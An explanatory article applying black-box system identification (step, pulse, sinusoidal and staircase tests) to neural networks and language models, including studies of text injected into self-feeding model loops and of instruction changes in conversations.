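# Black-box measurement of neural networks with step, sinusoidal and arbitrary inputs

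## Treating a neural network as a system to be measured

In black-box measurement, an experimenter chooses a system's inputs, records its outputs, and works out how the system behaves from these records alone. Engineers test amplifiers and filters this way, and building a mathematical model from such records is called system identification. The same procedure applies to a neural network, a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers (its weights) that training has adjusted to fit examples. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text and returns probabilities for the next piece of text. Anyone who can send prompts to such a model and read the replies can treat it as a black box.

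A thermocouple, for example, can be calibrated and recalibrated without a theory of how electrons move in its wires. It is a pair of wires of different metals whose junction produces a voltage that varies with temperature. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) at the National Physical Laboratory, the United Kingdom's institute for measurement standards, explain how it is calibrated. Somebody records the voltage at a set of known temperatures, then uses that relation to infer temperature from voltage. One practical worry at the laboratory is that high temperatures degrade the wires and shift the relation by an unknown amount. The laboratory's remedy is a thermocouple with a small metal ingot inside. While the ingot melts, the indicated temperature levels off, and the metal's known melting point provides a fresh reference.

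A thermometer also takes time to respond. When it is moved from cold water into hot, its reading climbs for some seconds before it settles, so a reading taken too early is wrong even if the table of voltages is perfect. Engineers are mostly interested in how an amplifier responds over time. They feed it a steady tone and measure the gain, which is the size of the output divided by the size of the input, and the phase, which is how far the output wave lags behind the input wave. Both usually change with the pitch of the tone.

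### Calibration in two senses

Comparing the thermocouple's voltages with known temperatures is a calibration. The third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012) defines calibration in two steps. The first step establishes, under specified conditions, a relation between the values that measurement standards provide and the instrument's corresponding indications, each with its uncertainty. The second uses this information to establish a relation for getting a measurement result from an indication. For the thermocouple, the first step yields a table of voltages at known temperatures, and the second yields the curve that converts a new voltage into degrees. Uncertainty here is a non-negative number, such as a standard deviation, that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the quantity.

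JCGM warns that people often mistake the first step of calibration for the whole process, and that they often confuse calibration with adjustment, which means altering the instrument until its readings agree with the standard.

Both warnings carry over to networks. Suppose a language model marks essays out of ten. In step one, the tester gives it essays for which a panel of examiners has already agreed a mark, and records the model's marks. In step two, the tester uses these results to derive a rule for converting a model mark of, say, seven into a panel mark with a margin of error. Retraining the model until its marks match the panel's would be an adjustment, and the tester would then have to calibrate it again. Much testing of networks reasonably stops after step one, because the tester wants to know how the network behaves and doesn't plan to use it as an instrument. Adel and colleagues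 mostly consider networks that are used as instruments, replacing a physics equation to turn raw readings into a measurement result.

The vocabulary of metrology is under revision, and voting on the draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), ran from 21 April to 14 July 2026. One proposal was to redefine "uncertainty" as the doubt that remains after a measurement. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of a January session, two thirds of about 450 people who answered a poll liked the proposal, but half also wanted more justification, and the drafters kept the older statistical wording.

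"Calibration" has a different meaning in machine learning than in metrology, and black-box measurement needs the metrological sense. Levene compares the two in *Calibration in machine learning*. Machine-learning researchers call a network that predicts the probability of rain calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain turn out wet. They check this on a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against predicted probability and should show a diagonal line. Levene, who is also at the National Physical Laboratory, sees a resemblance between the two senses because the observed frequencies serve as a reference. But the resemblance is limited. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a program that announces 30 per cent every morning is calibrated in the machine-learning sense, even though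 its output carries no information about which days will be wet. A thermometer that always showed the yearly average would fail at the first step of a metrological calibration, because its indication would not change with the temperature.

### Where system identification came from

The name "identification" goes back to the electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh. In *General System Identification*, Gaines quotes his description of the problem as "determining the input-output relationships of a black box by experimental means". Other terms in use at the time included "characterization", "measurement" and "gedanken experiments", but Zadeh thought "identification" was the clearest. His formal statement starts with a black box, the space of inputs it accepts, and a class of models known beforehand to contain a model of the box. The task is to observe how the box responds to various inputs and find a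 model in the class that responds to every input in the space exactly as the box does.

In *On the Identification Problem*, Zadeh (1956) then worked through the case of devices without memory. He tested them with sine waves of different amplitudes and frequencies and measured the describing function, which is the gain and phase of the part of the output at the input's frequency. For one class of device, he could recover the full input-output curve from the describing function by solving an integral equation. Gaines suspects that the impulse for a general theory came instead from a paper by Moore, a year or so earlier, on machines that pass through discrete states. If so, the field dealt with strings of symbols as well as voltages from the start, although most later work was on voltages and other continuous quantities.

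By 1962 the ambition had grown. Zadeh (1962), in *From Circuit Theory to System Theory*, described the classical theory of electrical networks as shrinking to a specialised branch of a broader discipline. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, credit him with naming, in those years, the elements that still organise the subject: the data, the model and the matching criterion. The data are the recorded inputs and outputs. The model comes from a set of candidates, each with its own value of some parameters $\theta$. The criterion says how well a candidate fits, and the usual one is the sum of squared differences between the observed output $y(t)$ and the model's output $\hat y(t\mid\theta)$, so that the best candidate is

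$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bigl(y(t)-\hat y(t\mid\theta)\bigr)^2 .$$

Schoukens and Ljung put validation, the check on whether the chosen model is good enough, alongside the other three. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) divides the work into five steps: testing and data collection, choice of a model class, choice of a structure within it, parameter estimation, and validation. The same text makes a more important point, that a black-box model is built from the data alone, so the data must already contain everything relevant about the system. Clever fitting therefore cannot make up for a poorly chosen test input.

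Gaines lists several things that Zadeh's first definition left out, including randomness and purpose, which both bear directly on language models. Most chatbots choose each word at random from a weighted set of options, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Requiring "identical" responses is then meaningless, and an experimenter can ask only for a degree of approximation. Purpose matters because a model of the box that is good enough to predict tomorrow's average reply may be useless for predicting the worst reply in a million. The experimenter has to decide which of these the test is for before choosing any inputs.

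### Input, output, state

At each moment $t$ a system receives an input $u(t)$ and gives an output $y(t)$. Its state $x(t)$ is whatever it carries over from past inputs that affects its present output. Schoukens and Ljung write the general case in two lines:

$$x(t+1)=f\bigl(x(t),u(t),w(t)\bigr),\qquad y(t)=h\bigl(x(t),u(t)\bigr)+v(t).$$

The function $f$ updates the state $x$, and $h$ computes the output from the state and the input. Measurement noise $v$ affects only a single reading, but process noise $w$ enters the state and so can alter everything that follows. An experimenter with a black box controls the input $u$ and observes the output $y$ but has no access to $x$, as *System identification for passive linear quantum systems* (2013) states in a review of the classical theory. A memoryless system has no state, so its output is just $h(u(t))$ plus noise. In a system with a state, the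 future depends on the past, which Ljung describes in *Perspectives on System Identification* as a main feature of dynamical systems.

Two properties make a system easy to measure. The first is linearity. Suppose input $u_1$ alone gives output $y_1$ and input $u_2$ alone gives $y_2$, starting from rest each time. The system is linear if the combined input $a\,u_1+b\,u_2$ gives $a\,y_1+b\,y_2$ for any numbers $a$ and $b$. The Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, $F=1.8\,C+32$, has a straight-line graph but is not linear in this sense, because doubling the input does not double the output. Engineers avoid this problem by measuring changes from a baseline, because a rise of 10 degrees Celsius is always a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit.

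The second property is time invariance, which means that delaying the input delays the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. A system can have either property without the other. An amplifier whose gain falls as its battery runs down is linear at every moment but not time-invariant. Time invariance without linearity is also possible, as in a device that squares its input.

### Why one test is enough for a linear time-invariant system

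Count time in whole steps and let the test input be a unit impulse: the value 1 at time zero and 0 at all other times. Call the recorded output $h(0),h(1),h(2),\dots$, the impulse response. Any other input is a row of impulses of different heights, one at each moment, and the two properties then do all the work. By time invariance, an impulse that arrives at time $k$ gives the same response $k$ steps later. By linearity, an impulse of height $u(k)$ gives a response $u(k)$ times as large, and the responses to all the impulses add up. So the output for any input whatever, with the system at rest before it, is

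$$y(t)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}h(k)\,u(t-k).$$

This is the convolution formula. Nothing in it remains to be measured once $h$ is known.

Schoukens and Ljung use the example of a system whose output depends on the last two inputs: $y(t)=a_1u(t-1)+a_2u(t-2)$. If $a_1=0.6$ and $a_2=0.3$, a unit impulse gives the outputs 0, 0.6, 0.3 and then zeros, so the impulse response contains the two coefficients. A step, which is an input that jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, gives 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and so on. Each value of the step response is the running total of the impulse response, so subtracting each value from the next recovers 0.6 and 0.3. Either test is therefore enough to predict the response to an untried input. For an input of 2 followed by −1 and then zeros, the formula gives 0, 1.2, 0 and −0.3.

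Sinusoids lead to the same place by another road. Feed the system a sinusoid of frequency $\omega$ (in radians per step) and, once it has settled, the output is a sinusoid of the same frequency with a different size and a shift. The complex number

$$H(\omega)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}h(k)\,e^{-i\omega k}$$

holds both: its magnitude is the gain and its angle is the phase. In the example, a constant input has $\omega=0$ and a gain of 0.9, which is the level the step response settled at. The fastest possible alternation, +1, −1, +1, −1, has $\omega=\pi$, and there $H=-0.6+0.3=-0.3$, so the output is less than a third as large and upside down. A sweep that records gain and phase at every frequency determines $h$, because the Fourier transform runs backwards:

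$$h(k)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}H(\omega)\,e^{i\omega k}\,d\omega .$$

In continuous time, the sum in the convolution formula becomes an integral. The Laplace transform turns this integral into a multiplication, so the transformed output equals the transformed input times a fixed function determined by the system.

So the step, the impulse and the full sweep give the same information, and any one of them determines the response to every other input. This assumes ideal tests on a stable system, with no noise and a recording that runs until the output has died away or levelled off. In practice the three tests differ considerably, because an impulse puts little energy into the system and a sweep takes a long time.

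### Why one test fails for a squaring device

The system $y=u^2$ has no memory and does not change with time, but it is not linear. When its input steps from 0 to 1, its output jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. An experimenter who assumed linearity would infer a gain of 1 and predict that an input of 3 gives 3, but it gives 9. The step response also cannot distinguish $y=u^2$ from $y=u$ or $y=u^3$, since all three map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1.

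Addition fails as well. Two inputs of 1, applied separately, give outputs that sum to 2. Applied together they give 4. In general

$$(u_1+u_2)^2=u_1^2+u_2^2+2u_1u_2,$$

and the last term belongs to neither input alone. No collection of separate tests of $u_1$ and $u_2$ can show it to someone who has assumed that responses add.

A sine wave is an even worse test. For the input $A\cos\omega t$, the output is $\tfrac{A^2}{2}+\tfrac{A^2}{2}\cos 2\omega t$, a constant plus a wave at twice the input frequency (a harmonic), with nothing at the input frequency itself. A sweep that recorded only the gain at the input frequency would measure zero at every frequency, as if the device produced no output.

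The experimenter can measure a gain, but it depends on the conditions. A step from a baseline $u_0$ to $u_0+d$ changes the squaring device's output by $2u_0d+d^2$, so the gain is $2u_0+d$, which varies with both the baseline and the size of the step. The response of physical structures also depends on the conditions, in less simple ways. Schoukens and Ljung show vibration tests on the wing of a fighter aircraft in which the resonance frequency and damping shift as the shaker pushes harder, because of friction and gaps in the bolted connection between the wing and a missile. They explain that a linear system that depends on two past inputs can be pictured as a plane above those inputs, which a few points determine. A nonlinear system is a surface that may bend in any way, so measurements over one region don't determine its shape over another. They therefore advise covering the whole range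 of interest in the experiment and avoiding extrapolation. This is easy enough for the squaring device, because a staircase of input levels traces the parabola. With many past inputs, or with a prompt hundreds of words long, the region to cover is enormous.

Noise also becomes harder to handle. If a zero-mean disturbance $w$ enters before the squaring, the output is $(u+w)^2=u^2+2uw+w^2$. The error now grows with the input, and its average is the variance of $w$ rather than zero, so averaging more runs does not remove this bias. Similarly, if a language model draws its words at random, the average of many replies may differ from what the model would give with the randomness switched off.

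### Three arrangements for testing a language model

Whether a language model has a state, and what kind, depends on what text the experimenter keeps in front of it from one input to the next. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes the model as taking all the text in front of it, called the context, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returning a probability for each possible next token. The weights do not change while the model generates text, so the probabilities vary only with the context.

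In the first arrangement, every prompt gets a fresh context, so the model is memoryless across prompts and the $i$-th result is $y_i=h(u_i)$ plus random variation. Within a single reply, the model still builds on its own earlier words. If each prompt contains a number and that number jumps from 10 to 50 after twenty prompts, the first reply after the jump is already at its final level, apart from random variation. A slow sinusoid of numbers likewise produces no lag. Any lag comes from something else, such as a chatbot's memory feature left on, a change of model by the provider in mid-test, or a mistake in the script that sends the prompts. Sending the same prompts again in shuffled order is an easy check, since a memoryless system gives the same answers in any order to within the variation between repeated runs. This arrangement measures the shape of $h$, which can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

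In the second arrangement the inputs arrive one after another in a single running conversation. Now the context is the state. After the $k$-th exchange it grows by the new prompt and the reply,

$$x_{k+1}=(x_k,\;u_k,\;y_k),$$

and a step test can have a real transient. A user might write ten formal messages and then switch to slang, and the experimenter would count how many turns pass before the model's replies follow. Because replies stay in the transcript beside the prompts, the output at one turn also influences the next. An experimenter who wants the effect of the inputs alone can delete the replies or put a fixed text in their place.

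This state is a text, and the experimenter can usually read most of it, unlike the charge on a hidden capacitor in an amplifier. The experimenter can also save it and restart from the same point repeatedly. But the text keeps growing. Farid notes that the process never returns to an earlier state, so a claim that the model has settled can apply only to the recent part of the text. The experimenter therefore has to test for time invariance rather than assume it. The obvious test is to deliver the same step after 5 turns of baseline and again after 50, and compare the two responses. There is reason to expect them to differ, since the second step has ten times as much earlier text to overcome.

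In the third arrangement the outputs come back as inputs. This is how a language model writes anything longer than one token. Farid writes it as

$$y_{n+1}\sim\pi_T(\,\cdot\mid s_n),\qquad s_{n+1}=(s_n,\,y_{n+1}),$$

where $s_n$ is the context after $n$ tokens, $\pi_T$ is the distribution over next tokens and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the lottery more or less even. Each token drawn joins the context and helps determine the next draw. The experimenter chooses the opening text and the temperature and then mostly watches. The randomness of the draw, which in the first arrangement blurs one reply and is then forgotten, is process noise here, because a chance word stays in the state.

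A model left to continue its own text may fall into a repetition loop, in which it keeps repeating a phrase. Farid studied these loops in GPT-2 and Pythia, two openly available model families, and found that escape from them follows the law physicists use for a particle that random jolts knock out of a well. The depth of the well is the gap $\Delta$ between the model's raw score for the repeated token and its score for the best competitor. At temperature $T$ the competitor's chance relative to the repeated token is $e^{-\Delta/T}$, so with a gap of 5 and a temperature of 1 it comes up about once in 150 draws. A text of $N$ tokens gives roughly $N$ chances to escape, so escape becomes likely once $N e^{-\Delta/T}$ reaches about 1, at $T\approx\Delta/\ln N$. For the same gap, this temperature is about 1.1 for a text of a hundred tokens and about 0.54 for ten thousand. Farid's experiments support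 the dependence on $1/\ln N$, though the gap widens while the loop runs and then levels off. Farid also tried three ways of breaking loops automatically, such as raising the temperature when one begins. All three removed exact loops, but none gave more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. The proposed explanation is that the context keeps the model in the loop, while the remedies change only how tokens are sampled.

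Recurrent networks read their input one item at a time and use each item to update a set of internal numbers, $x_t=f(x_{t-1},u_t)$, so they carry a state of their own regardless of what the experimenter does with the transcript. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that treats language models as dynamic systems in this form, and points to architectures such as Mamba that build the state equations of control theory into their design. In a black-box test, the experimenter cannot see a recurrent network's fixed-size state, and can restore it from saved text only by feeding in the whole input history again. The experimenter therefore has to reset the network before each run or allow for the state left by the previous one.

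### Choosing an input, a readout and a time axis

Some networks fit the engineer's scheme easily. Adel and colleagues mention recurrent networks among the methods for forecasting from environmental sensors, such as underwater microphones. A network that receives sound levels at regular intervals has an input whose amplitude varies over time, much as an amplifier does.

Linearity is defined in terms of adding inputs and multiplying them by numbers, and text allows neither. There is no such thing as twice the prompt "Please summarise this letter". Gaines described this problem long before language models existed. He was writing about studies of animal behaviour, where the records are often purely descriptive and contain no measurements. He called linear techniques "totally inapplicable" to such strings of symbols and recommended automata theory and grammatical inference instead. Alternatively,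 the experimenter can supply the missing numbers.

The input is then a quantity expressed in the prompt, such as a number written in the question, the number of worked examples with wrong answers, or the strength of a stated opinion on a scale from one to seven. Each choice has side effects. Going from 99 to 100 raises the value by one but also adds a digit, and the model may respond to that instead. On an opinion scale, nobody can say whether the distance from 2 to 3 equals the distance from 6 to 7, so treating them as steps of the same size is partly a convention.

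The readout is the number that the experimenter extracts from the reply. It can be a figure in the text, the probability the model assigns to a particular token, the share of "yes" answers among fifty repeated replies, or a score from a human reader. The experimenter must decide before the test begins how to treat replies that contain no usable number, such as refusals, or they will be tempted to make up a rule that suits the results.

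The choice of readout can determine whether a system looks linear. Suppose that a model answers yes or no, and that the log-odds of yes, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal $2u$, where $u$ is the input. A step of 1 in $u$ then always raises the log-odds by 2. The probability, however, rises from 0.50 to 0.88 when $u$ goes from 0 to 1, and only from 0.88 to 0.98 when $u$ goes from 1 to 2. The gain in probability falls from 0.38 to 0.10 although the model is unchanged. Linearity is therefore a property of the whole chain, from how the experimenter writes the number into the prompt to how the reply is converted back into a number, and a report that a model "is nonlinear" means little unless it describes both conversions.

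Some outputs are categories instead of numbers. If a model sorts letters into complaints, enquiries and orders, these categories cannot be ranked and have no distances between them. The ISO/IEC draft has a new chapter on such properties, with entries for "examination calibration" and "examination uncertainty", which correspond to the terms for quantities. Counting the outputs still gives numbers, such as the share of letters the model classifies as complaints.

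The experimenter must also choose a unit of time. Farid distinguishes three candidates for time in a language model: the layers through which a text passes inside the network, the steps of training, and the tokens the model generates. Layers can't be observed without access to the internals, and training changes the system under test, so only tokens suit a black-box experiment on a finished model. The experimenter can also count prompts or turns of a conversation. Seconds are seldom a good choice, because the speed of a reply depends mainly on the provider's computers. In the first arrangement, time is counted in prompts, but their order is arbitrary, and a "sinusoidal input over time" is a list of input values that the experimenter chose to arrange as a wave. In the second, time advances by turns, and in the third by tokens. A frequency of 0.1 therefore means one cycle in ten prompts, ten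 turns or ten tokens, and there is no fixed rate for converting between these units.

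## Step and pulse inputs

In a step test, the experimenter holds the input at a baseline until the output stops changing, then switches the input to a new value and holds it there, recording the output until it settles again. If the output is still drifting when the input switches, the recording mixes the response to the step with the response to earlier inputs. With a language model, the experimenter can run a second conversation without the step to see how the replies would have changed anyway.

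### Reading a step response

Many systems close a constant fraction of the remaining gap in each unit of time, as a thermometer in hot water roughly does. Engineers call such a system first-order. If its input jumps by 1 at time zero, its output moves away from the baseline by

$$y(t)=K\bigl(1-e^{-t/T}\bigr),$$

where $K$ is the gain and $T$ is the time constant. The output covers 63 per cent of the change by $t=T$, 86 per cent by $2T$, 95 per cent by $3T$ and 98 per cent by $4T$.

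The gain is the settled change in the output divided by the jump in the input. The time constant $T$ is the time at which the output crosses 63 per cent of its final change. Some systems also have a delay $L$ during which the output does not change, and the formula then holds with $t-L$ in place of $t$. Noise makes the first movement hard to see, so estimating $L$ and $T$ from two later crossings is safer. A first-order response with a delay crosses 28 per cent at $L+T/3$ and 63 per cent at $L+T$. If a model's replies cross these levels 4 and 8 turns after the jump, then $T$ is 6 turns and $L$ is 2.

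Overshoot is the amount by which the output passes its final level, as a share of the final change. Suppose a user asks for shorter answers, and the replies fall from 300 words to 40 before settling at 100. They pass the final level by 60 words and the final change is 200 words, so the overshoot is 30 per cent. A first-order system never overshoots, but a second-order system can. Its overshoot is $e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$, where the damping ratio $\zeta$ is between 0 and 1. A ratio of 0.5 gives 16 per cent. In a noisy recording, a single extreme reply can look like overshoot, so the experimenter has to repeat the test before concluding that the system overshoots.

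### Steps stay and pulses end

A step stays at its new value, so it shows where the output ends up under a lasting change. A pulse returns to the baseline after some time $w$, so it shows whether the output returns too. Since a pulse is a step up followed by an equal step down, the response of a linear time-invariant system to it is $s(t)-s(t-w)$, where $s$ is the step response. In a first-order system with time constant $T$ and a step response that settles at $K$, the output climbs to $K(1-e^{-w/T})$ during the pulse and then decays with the same time constant. A pulse that lasts a tenth of $T$ moves the output less than 10 per cent of the way to $K$.

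With a language model, whether an input is a step or a pulse depends on where the text goes. A chatbot receives the developer's instructions in a system prompt ahead of the conversation. These instructions affect every turn until someone changes them, so changing them is a step. A user's message stays in the transcript even though the user sends it only once, so to make it a pulse, the experimenter has to delete both the message and the replies it influenced.

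*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment on how the effect of a prompt fades. The prompts in each pair differ by a single word, by a paraphrase, by language, or completely, and both are followed by the same human-written passage. Because the passage is fixed, the model's own replies cannot carry the difference forward. The paper's theory predicts that a larger difference between the prompts makes the remaining effect larger but leaves its decay exponent $\alpha$ unchanged. An effect that falls like $n^{-\alpha}$ after $n$ tokens has no time constant. With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, it shrinks by 29 per cent each time the passage doubles in length, so most of the decay happens early and a small effect remains for a very long time.

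### A small network with two very different step responses

The prediction that size affects only the amplitude of a response would fail for even a very small recurrent network. Consider a single unit with the update rule

$$x(t+1)=\tanh\bigl(0.9\,x(t)+u\bigr).$$

The function $\tanh$ is S-shaped, nearly equals its argument close to zero, and stays between −1 and 1. If the unit starts at $x=0$ and the input $u$ jumps from 0 to 0.01, the state goes through 0.010, 0.019 and 0.027, takes nine steps to cover 63 per cent of the change, and settles near 0.097. If $u$ jumps to 1 instead, the state goes through 0.762, 0.934 and 0.951 and settles near 0.952.

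The speed of the final approach follows from the slope of the curve. At a settled state $x^*$, the slope of $\tanh$ is $1-x^{*2}$, so a small deviation $e$ from that state obeys

$$e(t+1)\approx 0.9\,(1-x^{*2})\,e(t),\qquad T=\frac{-1}{\ln\bigl[0.9\,(1-x^{*2})\bigr]}.$$

The deviation shrinks to 89 per cent of its previous size at each step for $u=0.01$, and to 8 per cent for $u=1$. The third row of the table shows a small step from a high baseline.

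| Input jump | Change in settled output | Gain | Local time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.097 | 9.7 | 8.7 steps |
| 0 to 1 | 0.952 | 0.95 | 0.4 steps |
| 1 to 1.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.4 steps |

Someone who ran only the small test would predict an output of 9.7 for an input of 1, which the unit cannot produce. Anyone who ran only the large test would call the unit fast and underestimate its response to small inputs by a factor of ten. The unit's speed also depends on the direction of the step. After the jump from 0 to 1, the state covers 90 per cent of its rise in two steps. When the input drops back to 0, the state takes 16 steps to cover 90 per cent of the fall. It has to pass through the region where the unit is slow, so the response to a short, strong pulse has a long tail.

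Testing a nonlinear network with one step size is not enough to characterise it. A usable report gives the baseline, size and direction of each step, and covers several of each. The simplest check for nonlinearity is to double the step and see whether the whole response doubles. The same dependence on amplitude appears under random inputs.

### Staircases that rise and fall

A staircase test raises the input through a series of levels, holds each one until the output settles, and then lowers the input through the same levels. If the output at a given level differs between the way up and the way down, the output depends on the input's history as well as its present value, which engineers call hysteresis.

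The unit above passes the test because it has only one settled state for each input. Raising the weight from 0.9 to 1.5 gives it two settled states for inputs between about −0.21 and 0.21. When the input follows a staircase from −0.5 to 0.5 in increments of 0.1, the state stays negative until the input reaches 0.3, then jumps to a positive value. On the way down, it stays positive until the input reaches −0.3. At an input of exactly 0, the state is −0.86 on the way up and +0.86 on the way down, a difference that no single step test from rest would reveal.

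Ordinary lag can look like hysteresis. If the experimenter holds each stair of a first-order system for one time constant, the readings on the way up and on the way down differ by about 1.2 times the change one stair would eventually cause. With holds of four time constants, the difference falls to about 4 per cent of that change. The experimenter should therefore repeat the staircase with longer holds, because a gap due to lag shrinks towards zero, whereas the gap in the unit with two settled states remains. In a conversation, the length of the text can also cause a gap, since the second half of the staircase always has more text than the first. To separate this from an effect of direction, the experimenter can run a second conversation that goes down first and then up. Only an effect of direction would then change the sign of the difference between the second half and the first.

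*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measures the area between the descending and recovering parts of an agent's emotional tone. The agent has a programmed state for this tone, with adjustable inertia. The area was zero without the state, 4.36 with simple persistence, 6.85 with moderate inertia and 21.19 with high inertia. The measure clearly detects memory. However, inertia is a form of lag, and the area alone does not show whether the gap would remain in a slower experiment.

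*Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) reports single-step tests in which vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, received one personality instruction and later the opposite one. The models mostly followed the new instruction. On a standard questionnaire, for instance, neuroticism scores after the switch were 4.375 when the target was high and 1.000 when it was low. But the new personality was generally weaker than when the same instruction came first, probably because some of the old one remained.

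*Layered Mutability* (2026) applies a step and then reverses it. Editing an agent's description of itself changed its responses a great deal, and undoing the edit did not restore the original responses. The changes are measured as edit distance, the share of the text that would have to change to turn one response into another. This distance was already 0.73 to 0.77 after the edit alone, so it had little room to grow. The distance for unedited runs is zero by construction, so it is unknown how far two unedited runs would differ by chance. Two answers with the same meaning but different wording also have a large edit distance, so the result is weak evidence of hysteresis in behaviour.

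### Injecting text into a self-feeding loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran a pulse test on language models that were fed their own output. In the main experiment, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini was prompted to continue an opening text. Each continuation, about 600 characters long, was added to the context for the next one, and the loop ran for 30 steps. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted a passage of 20 to 400 tokens from the late part of another run, so it read like a plausible continuation. Each dose was tested in 200 runs, spread over five families of opening texts.

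The readout was the cluster that a run's text fell into. A second model converted the last 4,000 characters of the context into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text. An algorithm then sorted the embeddings, compressed to ten numbers each, into 12 clusters. A run "switched" if it ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same opening text. Because gpt-4o-mini's output is partly random, two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters 34.7 per cent of the time.

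| Injected tokens | Switched | Above undisturbed pairs | Jumped at injection and stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 points | 3.5% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 points | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

The half-effect dose, at which half of the runs switch, is about 40 tokens, or two sentences. Three estimation methods gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 8.5 to 242 because only five families of opening texts were available. The half that switch also include runs that would have differed without any injection, as 35 per cent of undisturbed pairs did. The midpoint between that baseline and the plateau of 67 per cent is 51 per cent, which happens to fall at nearly the same dose.

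Runs that switched clusters often did not stay in the new one. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs switched when the passage arrived. Of these, 32 were still in the new cluster at the end, 13 had gone back and 24 had moved elsewhere. The content of the passage also affected how often runs switched. In a smaller experiment with 50 runs per condition, 54 per cent switched after a passage from another run, 24 per cent after an off-topic paragraph and 18 per cent after random words.

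### Bounded and full history

These results come from a loop that kept only the last 12,000 characters of history. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with full history and doses of up to 3,000 tokens, using two measures of lasting change. The looser measure counts runs that jump to another cluster at injection and end outside their original cluster. The stricter one requires a run to end in the cluster it jumped into.

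With bounded history, neither measure reached 50 per cent. At 400 tokens, the stricter measure was 16 per cent and the looser measure was about 36 per cent, although the counts above give 28 per cent. With full history, the looser measure reached 53 per cent at 400 tokens and levelled off at 75 to 80 per cent from 1,500 tokens. The stricter measure reached 51 per cent at 1,500 tokens, with an interval from 41 to 61 per cent, then fell to 32 per cent at 2,000 tokens.

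About half of this dip comes from the timing of the readout. Just after a large injection, the last 4,000 characters consist mostly of the injected passage, so the "new cluster" describes that passage rather than the model's own writing. When Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, most of the dip disappeared.

The figures in Kaplanski's study cast doubt on its conclusion that a loop with bounded history recovers because the window pushes the injected passage out after 10 to 15 steps. At 600 characters a step, the 14 steps after the injection add about 8,400 characters, so a 12,000-character window should still contain a 400-token passage at the end of the run.

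The loops also differed before the memory limit could have had an effect. At 400 tokens, 68 per cent of the full-history runs jumped at the moment of injection, compared with 35 per cent of the bounded ones. The context was still shorter than 12,000 characters, so both loops had the same text available. Differences in the clusters between the two experiments might explain this. The comparison doesn't establish how much of the difference is due to memory, although a model can reasonably be expected to respond longer to text it can still read.

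### Separating the model from the update rule

A loop consists of a model and a rule for building the next context, and an injection can act through either. An appending loop adds each output $y_t$ to the context $x_t$, as in ordinary text generation, while a replacing loop uses only the latest output as the next context, so $x_{t+1}=y_t$. Kaplanski tested two replacing loops, one in which the model paraphrased its last output and one in which it summarised and then negated it.

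Under the "overwrite" condition, the injected passage replaces the output $y_{15}$. In a replacing loop, the next context is then only the passage, so the run continues from a new starting point however hard the model is to influence. Under the "insert" condition, the model receives the passage once, alongside its normal context, and its own output goes into the next context as usual. Any lasting effect must therefore have passed through the model's output. Each percentage below comes from 50 runs.

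| Loop | Tokens | Switched, overwrite | Switched, insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and append | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue and append | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase and replace | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase and replace | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise, negate and replace | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarise, negate and replace | 200 | 92% | 12% |

The insert column shows that most of the replacing loops' extreme fragility in the overwrite column comes from the update rule. Insertion is the only true pulse in the study, because the passage leaves the context. In the appending loop, insertion switched 36 to 40 per cent of the runs, about as many as differed in the main experiment with no injection. A passage that the model sees once thus had no clear lasting effect on the cluster.

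Kaplanski also varied the time of the injection, which tests time invariance. In the appending loop, injections at steps 5, 15 and 25 switched 60, 54 and 62 per cent of the runs, and these differences are within the error. In a loop that imitated a dialogue between a curious user and a helpful assistant, the figures were 72, 78 and 52 per cent. Kaplanski interprets the drop at step 25 as the conversation becoming harder to redirect. But a passage injected at step 25 has only four steps to switch a run before the final reading, which could produce a similar drop.

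All the dose estimates come from gpt-4o-mini. A repeat on gpt-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, reproduced the general pattern but did not cover the half-effect dose or the lasting changes. No other company's models were tested. The results also depend on the clustering method. At 400 tokens, a different method raised the share of runs that jumped and stayed from 16 to 39.5 per cent. A change of cluster may reflect a new topic or only a new tone, so the 40-token figure does not show how much text it takes to make a model abandon a task or break a rule.

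### Changing the instructions during a conversation

When a customer asks an airline's chatbot to move a flight and then decides to cancel it, the change of goal is a step input. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) counts the turns from such a change until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it first uses a relevant tool such as a booking system, and until it achieves the goal. In engineering terms, the first count is a delay and the last is closer to a settling time. On one set of airline tasks, Google's Gemini recovered from 48.6 per cent of the changes.

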